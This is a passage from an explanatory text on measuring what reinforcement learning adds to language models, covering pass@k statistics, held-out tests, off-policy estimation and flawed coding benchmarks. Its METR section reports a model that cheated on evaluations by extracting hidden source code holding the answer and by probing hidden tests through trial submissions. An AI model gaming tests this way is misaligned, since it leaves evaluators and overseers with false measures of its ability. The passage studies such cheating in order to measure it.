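For a group of eight, this is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 7.7% when $p$ is 0.01, and 0.08% when $p$ is 0.0001. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve some of the time, much as a greedy learner gathers evidence only about the options it already takes. It could still learn something new, because training on some problems can improve a model's answers to others, as it did with majority votes.

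### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to separate new ability from more reliable use of old ability by giving a model many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a model's score on a test is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

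If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the rate drops to 0.01%, that chance is only 2.5%. The drop lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point at $k = 1$ but by about 90 points at $k = 256$.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 1%. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.01%, so its average accuracy has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But if a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the untrained model, or base model, overtakes the trained one at eight attempts per problem. At 256 attempts, the average chance of solving a problem is 96% for the base model and 51% for the trained model.

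To estimate pass@k, researchers draw $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of the groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula would give 0.41. That shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, whereas the estimator is right on average for any $k$ up to $n$.

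### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. With all six training algorithms they tested, the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when given 256 attempts at each problem. They concluded that training had made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, and had made some rare solutions even rarer. The same sharpening occurs when models train on self-generated labels, although here the reward was correct.

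Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagreed, arguing in their work on ProRL that longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. Both sides still accepted that the curves cross.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) checked whether a pass@k crossover was real. A deficit of one percentage point on 1,000 problems is ten problems, and another set of problems might reverse it. Separate error bars at each $k$ can't show whether the crossover is real, because estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same attempts, so a few unlucky problems can pull down the whole right-hand side of a curve.

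For each problem, Yang's test subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's, then averages the differences across problems to get a curve over all values of $k$. To estimate how far chance could move this curve, the test multiplies each problem's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same number for that problem at every $k$, and repeats this 4,000 times. The results give a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. Yang certifies a crossing only if the band lies entirely above zero at some $k$ and entirely below zero at a larger one.

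Yang applied the test to nine publicly available trained models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. The curves appeared to cross in six comparisons. Only one crossing met the standard, and it did so narrowly, with the band dipping below zero from $k = 114$ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After a correction for the number of tests, none met it. Four of the six apparent crossings, including the one that met the standard before the correction, came from models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence.

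This doesn't show that the crossings were false, because the test often had little chance of detecting them. For ProRL, with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, Yang estimated that the test would certify a real crossing of the expected size only 14% of the time. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts. With about a million responses in total, a related test for a loss alone had 88% power with 4,000 problems and 49% with 1,000.

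### Responses that run out of room

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models tend to ramble more than trained ones, so a tight limit lowers their scores more. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
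| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible but not certified |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Certified |

The tightest token limit hid the crossing and more than doubled the trained model's apparent lead on the first attempt, from 7.6 percentage points to 19.1. A limit can also make trained models score lower than the base model. On programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL showed no certified deficit. When the limit was 2,000 tokens, they ran out of space more often than the base model did, and both scored below it at every $k$ up to 64.

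For a cleaner comparison, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that don't appear in DeepScaleR's training data and set a limit of 32,000 tokens. The table gives the trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Where the base model first overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Between 11 and 61 attempts |
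| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No supported loss |

The crossing is therefore real for two models with 1.5 billion parameters but unsupported for two with 7 billion. The four models also had different training data and methods, so size may not explain the difference. The ProRL result weakens its makers' argument that long and varied training prevents the crossing, because ProRL was trained that way.

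### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

With 128 attempts per problem, pass@128 records only whether a model ever solved the problem. DeepScaleR solved 12 problems that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 33 that the base model did. For ProRL the numbers were 11 and 33. Yang calls the 33 problems, about 3% of the total, "locked". In other comparisons with a visible crossing, locked problems made up around 2%.

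The crossings disappear when the locked problems are removed. This is partly true by construction, because at 128 attempts those are the only problems on which the trained model can do worse than the base model. Removing the 33 hardest problems the base model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results, is a more informative test, and it left the crossings in place.

Some problems count as locked through bad luck. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 fails 128 times in a row 37% of the time. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these and ProRL never solved 44%, so chance could explain many of them. But chance can't explain the clearest cases. The base model solved two problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, 14 times each out of 128. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. If the success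 rate had stayed the same, the probability of failing all 128 times would be less than one in a million. In ProRL's run with the 16,000-token limit, 13 of 22 locked problems still had no correct answer after 4,352 attempts each.

On locked problems, the trained models almost always finished and gave an answer, so the token limit didn't cause their failures. In the 32,000-token runs, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the responses, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that weren't locked. In about half of the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common mistake. In 125 of 128 attempts at one problem, the trained model answered 89/125, which is 1/250 less than the correct answer, 179/250. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes identified the overlap that accounts for the difference, but then dropped it and returned to the usual mistake.

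For nine persistently locked problems, Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model and let it continue. ProRL never reached a correct answer from the first 128 tokens. Even with 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, it succeeded only 17% of the time.

According to Yang, two problems with the same success rate can fare so differently because sharpening favours a dominant wrong answer, as it can with self-generated labels, and a correct reward may be too weak to make up for this. Suppose a model gives the right answer to two problems 10% of the time. On the first, the other 90% goes to a single wrong answer, and on the second, it is spread over 90 wrong answers at 1% each. Squaring every probability and rescaling imitates sharpening. If a correct reward also multiplies the odds of the right answer by five, its probability rises to 85% on the second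 problem but still falls to 5.8% on the first.

Yang's fitted models suggest that success rates on hard problems rise on average, but unevenly, and that this unevenness is the main cause of the crossing. If two problems each have a success rate of 5%, their average pass@128 is almost 100%. If one has a rate of 10% and the other zero, the average success rate is the same, but the average pass@128 is about 50%. The average improvement conflicts with a simple sharpening account, which would suggest that the trained models become uniformly worse at hard problems.

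### Following the curves to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method, so Yang trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates, with different settings. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning, learning to imitate reference solutions to 1,405 problems. Yang tested them on 3,000 new problems, with 4,096 attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

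GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy more than fine-tuning did, by about 23 percentage points in the best-documented run compared with 12. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, ending with 10 to 17 fewer problems solved. The fine-tuned version stayed ahead of the base model throughout and ended with 24 more solved. GRPO also cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, while fine-tuning cut it to 8.6.

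The evidence that the fine-tuned version leads is stronger than the evidence that the GRPO versions trail. At 4,096 attempts, the confidence bands for all four GRPO versions still include zero, and only one of the four crossings is certified. The runs were also short and used a small model. Still, the contrast makes sense, because fine-tuning supplies correct solutions even to problems the model would never have solved by itself.

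### A theorem about the price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claims to settle the argument mathematically. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In Liu's model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies, and each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. The language model picks a strategy at random according to a set of weights. Training changes only the weights. If strategy $j$ starts with weight $w_j$ and has an average success rate of $f_j$ across all problems, then after training for a time $\tau$ its weight is proportional to

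$$w_j\, e^{\tau f_j}$$

The strategies' weights must add up to 1, so more weight on one strategy means less on another. The first assumption is that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any change that raises pass@1 therefore makes the model worse at one or more problems.

Suppose two problems can be solved only with algebra and a third only with a diagram, and the right method always works. A model that uses algebra 60% of the time and a diagram otherwise has a pass@1 of 53%. Training it to use algebra 90% of the time raises pass@1 to 63% but lowers its success rate on the third problem from 40% to 10%. With two attempts per problem, the base model already has a higher pass rate than the trained model, and with ten attempts it reaches 99.8%, compared with 88% for the trained model.

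A loss on one problem doesn't have to make the curves cross, so Liu needs a second assumption, that the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies whose average success rate is below the base model's overall rate. Training then takes weight away from every strategy that could solve those problems, and the base model must eventually overtake the trained one. If a generally successful strategy also works on the hardest problems, the curves may not cross.

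The first assumption is stronger than it may look, because it can fail even when each strategy is the best at something. In Liu's counterexample, one specialist solves the first problem 100% of the time and the second 90% of the time, and another does the reverse. Both solve a third problem 50% of the time. A generalist solves each of the first two 96% of the time and always solves the third. Shifting weight from the specialists to the generalist in the right proportions improves average accuracy without making any problem harder. Whether real models resemble the specialists or the generalist is an empirical question.

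Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". But Liu's model cannot represent a new strategy, or an old one that gets better at a problem, so Liu assumes this conclusion instead of proving it. The theorem does show how a perfectly correct reward can make some problems harder to solve if training only redistributes effort among existing methods. Liu trained no language model and relied on published curves for evidence. In the main example, a trained model leads by 14.9 percentage points with one attempt on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, but trails by 0.8 points with 256. After Yang's results, a deficit that small without a confidence interval is weak support for Liu's conclusion.

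### Which choices training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the gain within individual responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write solutions with occasional help from the trained model. At every token, a program compared the two models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. If these differed, it used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

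With the trained model supplying only about 4% of the tokens, accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The average response had more than 6,000 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens, and the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle understates the number. Each of these tokens also affects everything the base model writes afterwards.

The trained model usually began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with the same word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounted for about 35% of the gain. A single word can't contain much mathematics, so this part of the gain looks like old ability that the base model wasn't using. The later choices were harder to imitate. Accuracy was only 14.7% when the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base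 model, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed places reduced accuracy to 4.5%.

A sampling method that favours responses to which the base model already gives high probability did not consistently improve results on AIME. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training across three pairs of models. At least with this method and a limit of 8,192 tokens, simple sharpening therefore doesn't account for most of what training added.

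With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The combination solved 67.5%, which is significantly more than the trained model but not quite significantly more than the base model (the interval for that difference runs from −0.3 to 10.7 percentage points). Mixing whole responses from the two models, in proportions set to match the combination's first-attempt accuracy, gave only 61.5%.

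A model's own pass@256 can therefore understate the value of what it has learned. The trained model's choices helped solve problems that it often failed to solve alone, perhaps because its responses had become too similar. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created new lines of reasoning, or that the loss of variety caused the weaker result at 256 attempts. The combination also runs both models at every token, so it uses more computation than a single model for the same number of attempts.

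### Adding solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to help the model succeed on problems it couldn't solve. Before each of three rounds of training, they sampled up to 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They picked 20 to 43 problems that the model solved rarely or never, had a teacher model write solutions to them, and fine-tuned the original model on those solutions. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current level.

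Across five models and three tests, curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with individual results ranging from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 18. Counting each model's failures separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

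The title credits curriculum reinforcement learning, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the teacher's solutions, because no version received those solutions without the reinforcement learning that followed. In Yang's experiment, the fine-tuned model stayed ahead up to 4,096 attempts without any reinforcement learning, which suggests that outside solutions could account for much of the improvement.

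There is also reason to doubt the size of the gain. The paper doesn't report a token limit, and some of the base scores are very low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was built for long mathematical reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 15% of MATH-500. Responses being cut off at a token limit would explain these scores, and training could then raise pass@256 just by teaching models to finish sooner. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, although each AIME test has only 30 problems. Some first-attempt scores differ between its tables, with 63.9% in one and 46.1% in another for the same model and test.

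### Gains from a random reward

A more basic control is to reward a model at random, regardless of its answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or nothing from random rewards.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the 21-point gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning in Python code, which it writes but doesn't run. Its answers were more accurate when it did this, and training with random rewards made it do so more often. On average, random rewards should raise and lower the probability of each response equally. The researchers attribute the net effect to clipping, a part of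 GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability and that in practice favoured what the model was already likely to write.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before it was tested. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed more than half of them word for word. It completed none of the questions from a test published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model, but random ones didn't do so reliably. If a model has partly memorised the answers, training may only help it recall them. Both explanations could be true, since a model could recall answers and also return to a useful habit.

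Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29 points with correct rewards, eight more than with random rewards, and that difference is a better guide to what it learned from correctness than the whole gain. Yang's controlled runs used a smaller model from the same family and didn't test random rewards, and half of their test problems came from the larger collection that includes MATH-500. Some of the 23-point gain on the first attempt may therefore not have depended on correct rewards. Yang removed duplicates from the training data, but that doesn't remove the effect of anything the base model had already seen.

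### What a rise or fall in pass@k establishes

A certified fall at large $k$ means that the trained model solves fewer problems within $k$ attempts, at those sampling settings and that token limit. This matters to someone who can check many candidate solutions and keep one that works, but not to someone who will read only one answer. The model can still contain something useful for the problems it no longer solves, as the experiment with borrowed tokens showed.

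A rise or a fall is weak evidence about what happens at larger values of $k$. Success rates of 0.001 and 0.00001 will both usually produce no successes in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, the first gives a 98% chance of at least one success and the second a 4% chance. Yang's fitted models, based on 256 attempts, predicted the first GRPO crossings fairly well. But at 4,096 attempts, their central predictions put one of the GRPO versions ahead of the base model and the fine-tuned version behind it, the opposite of what happened.

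A rise at large $k$ shows that the model solves more problems within the budget, but not that the base model could not solve the additional ones. If the base model fails a problem 256 times, its true success rate on that problem could still be as high as 1.2%, using a 95% confidence limit. At that rate, at least one of another 256 attempts would very probably succeed.

Lucky guesses are another problem, because they could account for part of the base model's recovery at large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time, and in 4,096 attempts 98% of the time. Real guesses aren't uniform, but a base model that gives many different answers has more chances to hit the right one without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues (2026), whose work Yang cites, count an attempt only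 if its reasoning is also valid, and they argue that on this measure training with verifiable rewards does improve reasoning.

A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so no number of failures can prove that a solution was impossible for it. But a large enough increase in its success rate is, for practical purposes, a new ability. If a base model fails a new problem 4,096 times without reaching its length limit, its success rate is probably below 0.07%. If the trained model solves the same problem half the time, with valid reasoning, its success rate has risen roughly 700-fold.

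## Checks whose result the learner does not control

Comparing two models' success rates requires problems that neither model has seen and someone other than the models to mark the answers. Such a test is an outside check, meaning its result doesn't depend on the learner's own beliefs, choices or scores. Few checks meet that standard completely, because the learner, or the people training it, often decide which results to report, how many times to repeat a test and what counts as a pass. Any of these decisions can reintroduce the original error.

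### The winner of a noisy comparison

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good policies and tests each one, and every score includes normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If she picks the policy with the highest score, that score will be 1.54 too high on average, because that is the average of the highest of ten such draws. The bias comes from picking the highest score, since each test is unbiased on its own.

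Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where managers estimate the value of several projects and choose the one that looks best. In their simplest example, the best of three equally good options looks 0.85 better than it is. Smith and Winkler suggest that the resulting disappointments may be one reason why managers distrust such analyses. The overstatement is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. (The paper's original figures for this came from a faulty simulation, but Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) found the same pattern.)

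The simplest remedy is to test the winner again. Its new score will match its true quality on average, so the imaginary gain of 1.54 disappears. This works only if the developer reports the second score whatever it is. If she retests the top three and reports the best of the new scores, she again overstates the winner, by 0.85.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to pull each score towards the value expected before the test. As with noisy reward scores, this means halving each score's distance from the average if true quality varies as much as the noise does. The winner of ten such policies would score about 2.18 above the average, but its true quality would be about 1.09 above it. The correction needs no new tests, but it depends on an assumption about how much the policies vary. If the ten policies are in fact equal, halving the winner's distance from the average still leaves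 a false gain of 0.77. The scores give some evidence about how much the policies vary. If the scores differ no more than noise alone would explain, that suggests the policies are similar.

### Questions kept back

A held-out test uses data that the developer set aside at random before training. It detects a learner that has memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help with new questions. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the score has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

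That precision applies to the first use. Each time the developer sees a score and changes something in response, she learns a little about the test's answers. Suppose she writes 101 sets of random answers to the 1,000 questions and sees each set's score. She reverses all the answers in any set that scores below 50%, so every set now scores slightly above half, at 51.3% on average. She then answers each question by a majority vote of the 101 sets. The vote scores about 60% on this test and 50% on any other. Because it combines information from all 101 scores, it does better than the best of the original sets, which would have scored about 54%.

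*The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse held-out data more times before its results become unreliable. The developer never sees the held-out data. She submits a question, such as how accurate a given set of rules is, and a program works out the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the training figure. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with a little random noise added, and counts this use against a fixed limit. It also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out exactly how close the two figures were.

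Suppose the training set in the example also has 1,000 questions and the threshold is six percentage points. A set of random answers will score close to 50% on both sets of questions, so the program will nearly always return the training score. The developer can still reverse the answer sets that did badly in training and take a vote, which will score 60% on the training questions. But the vote will score about 50% on the held-out questions, so the program will usually report that score instead, showing that the gain was false. In a simulation with random labels, Dwork and colleagues found that an ordinary held-out test reported accuracy well above chance, while the reusable one did not.

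The program can answer very many questions as long as few of them expose a gap. Once the budget runs out, the developer needs new data. She also loses precision, because she may never detect a gap smaller than the threshold. No rule about access to the held-out data helps if they have the same faults as the training data, such as labels from the same mistaken judges.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks language models, also keeps part of its test data private so that AI companies can't tune their models to it as easily. OpenAI has tracked its own progress for years by measuring how well its models predict the next word fragment in text they have not trained on. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the average error on its main test fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. The measure doesn't depend on the model's evaluation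 of itself, but it can miss real progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from training after the prediction stage. Mowshowitz adds that there is little held-out text, as OpenAI acknowledges.

### Learning from random trials in the records

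A learner that sometimes chooses at random can use its records to estimate how well a different policy would have done. This is off-policy estimation. It requires three things for each round, which are the action, the result, and the probability with which the learner chose that action. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the records and $\pi$ is the new one, the estimate over $n$ rounds is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i)}{\mu(a_i)}\, r_i$$

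Here $a_i$ is the action in round $i$ and $r_i$ is its result. An action the old policy rarely took gets more weight, to make up for the rounds in which it took a different action.

Suppose that in 1,000 rounds a learner tried option B with a probability of 0.1, and B succeeded in 60 of 100 trials. For a policy that always chooses B, each of those successes counts ten times:

$$\frac{60}{0.1 \times 1{,}000} = 0.60$$

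Each round adds 10 to the total with a probability of about 0.06 and nothing otherwise, so the variance is $100 \times 0.06 - 0.6^2 = 5.64$. The standard error is $\sqrt{5.64/1{,}000}$, or about 0.075. If the learner's usual option succeeds half the time, B's lead of 0.10 is 1.3 standard errors, too little to establish that B is better.

A simpler calculation divides the 60 successes by the 100 trials. This also gives 0.60, but with a standard error of 0.049, because it ignores the random variation in how often the learner tried B. B's lead is then about two standard errors, which is borderline. A learner that makes both calculations and reports the more favourable one repeats the developer's mistake with the ten policies, so it should choose the method before it sees the results.

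The simpler calculation is misleading when the probabilities vary. Suppose half of a bookshop's customers are regulars. The shop shows book B to half of the regulars and a tenth of the others, and 80% of the regulars who see it buy it, compared with 40% of the others. Of all the customers who saw B, 73% bought it, but only 60% would if the shop showed it to everyone. Weighting each sale by the inverse of the probability that the shop would show that customer the book, then averaging over all customers, gives the correct 60%. The filter that corrected the patrol data worked on the same principle.

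Like that filter, the method can't help with options that the learner never tries, so a greedy learner has to explore first. It also works only if the recorded probabilities are right and conditions haven't changed. When sequences of actions are long, even good records contain few examples of any particular plan. If the old policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, only about one record in a million would follow a given plan from start to finish.

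### Changing only on strong evidence

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned such estimates into a rule for when to change policy. The learner splits its records into two parts, using the first to look for a promising new policy and the second to test it. It then calculates a lower confidence bound, a value that the new policy's true performance will exceed with a probability of, say, 95%. It adopts the new policy only if that bound is higher than the old policy's performance.

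For option B, treating the errors as normally distributed gives a lower bound of

$$0.60 - 1.645 \times 0.075 \approx 0.48$$

This is below 0.50, so the learner keeps its usual option. Even if B really succeeds 60% of the time, the learner would need about 3,500 rounds of such records to have an 80% chance of adopting it. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, which can be a poor assumption when a few heavily weighted rounds dominate the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that each round contributes between 0 and 10, gives a lower bound of 0.21. Thomas and his co-authors offer a tighter bound that keeps the 95% guarantee, along with approximate versions that need less data but don't strictly guarantee it.

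The rule limits how often the learner adopts a worse policy, but it also makes the learner miss many better ones. The limit applies to only one candidate. A learner that tests twenty candidates on the same records, none better than the old policy, will probably see one pass, like the researcher with twenty useless treatments. The learner can collect new records, or it can allow each candidate a twentieth of the total risk, which makes every candidate harder to accept. The rule also depends on the recorded results being correct. If the records contain a reward model's scores, the rule can give high confidence in an improvement that exists only in those scores.

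### Programs, proofs and games

The verifiable rewards used in mathematics and programming, like the rules of a game, do not depend on how sure the learner is.

Running a program on test inputs shows whether it works on those inputs. A program that gives wrong results on 1% of possible inputs will still pass a hundred random tests 37% of the time. A learner that can find out which inputs the tests use can pass by writing a program that works only on those inputs.

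A proof checker verifies that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, and it hardly ever accepts a wrong step. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that a sorting program works and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and a proof that it does will be valid.

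Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rely on proofs to control its own development. As Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe it, the machine rewrites its code whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Such a proof would have to start from axioms about the machine's surroundings and goals, and if one of those were false, the machine could validly prove that a harmful change was an improvement. Ren and colleagues also describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. They say that its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. (Schmidhuber, who made this criticism in 1987, is one of the survey's authors.)

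Games give a clear result, but only about the players who took part. A learner that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors can train a version that always plays paper, then one that always plays scissors, then one that always plays rock. Each version beats its predecessor every time, but after three rounds of training the learner is back where it started. Playing against older versions and against opponents the learner didn't produce would expose the cycle.

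### A benchmark with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model sees a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. It writes its own repair, which hidden tests then check. AI companies widely used the share of problems solved as a measure of progress. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

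OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too strict. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 26, the tests covered more than the description did. For example, one problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs. The remaining seven had other faults.

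The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had trouble with, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score about 84%, so a leading score of 80.9% left little room for honest improvement.

The scores could also rise because the problems and their solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's later release notes that the tests required but the description didn't mention. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems, each reproduced some of the original repairs or descriptions from memory. The benchmark therefore rejected some correct solutions and accepted some that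 models had remembered. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in this finding, because contaminated tests can make rivals look better. However, one of the contaminated models was OpenAI's own.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the problems to be broken, while engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Even by the lower estimate, only 72.6% of the problems were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. This can happen partly because some tests were too weak to reject incomplete repairs. The engineers named weak tests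 as the main fault in 9.4% of all problems and the agents in only 4.1%, so the automated review was less likely to catch the fault that inflates scores.

### Three estimates from the same attempts

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon. It gives a model more than a hundred programming tasks, whose length is the time each takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

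The estimate depends on how the attempts with detected cheating count.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

No way of scoring attempts that involve cheating is obviously right. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 30 involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which is unknown because it didn't try. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. In METR's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for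 several of the longest tasks, which is why the confidence interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can pass the tests, whether honestly or by cheating. More attempts would narrow the confidence intervals but would not settle which method to use.

Even the lowest figure may be too high, because METR counted any cheating it failed to detect as success. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

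METR's tasks were already becoming too easy before cheating was such a problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and too few were left to show where its ability ended. Lee also notes that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do.

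### Anthropic's index of its own automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for the public to see what happens inside AI companies. The scale runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work AI does entirely by itself. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached level 5.

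The evidence comes from Slack messages and other internal records. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that Anthropic sampled 20% of its activity each week in July, and that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic's own models also rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work.

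February's figure was below 1%, which limits how often the rater could have wrongly put tasks at level 4. If it had done so with 10% of the other tasks, the figure would almost certainly have been higher. So if the same rater applied the same standard to similar records in both months, false ratings can account for at most about one percentage point of August's 26%. But a newer version of Claude might apply the scale more generously. The records could also have changed, for instance if Claude now writes more of the descriptions of its own work. To test for both, Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of tasks from each month without knowing the month or Claude's rating.

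Accurate ratings would still measure only who did the work. Claude could lead a larger share of the research while the research got no better, or got worse. Surveying staff also has problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of employees' use of its models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR cited the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

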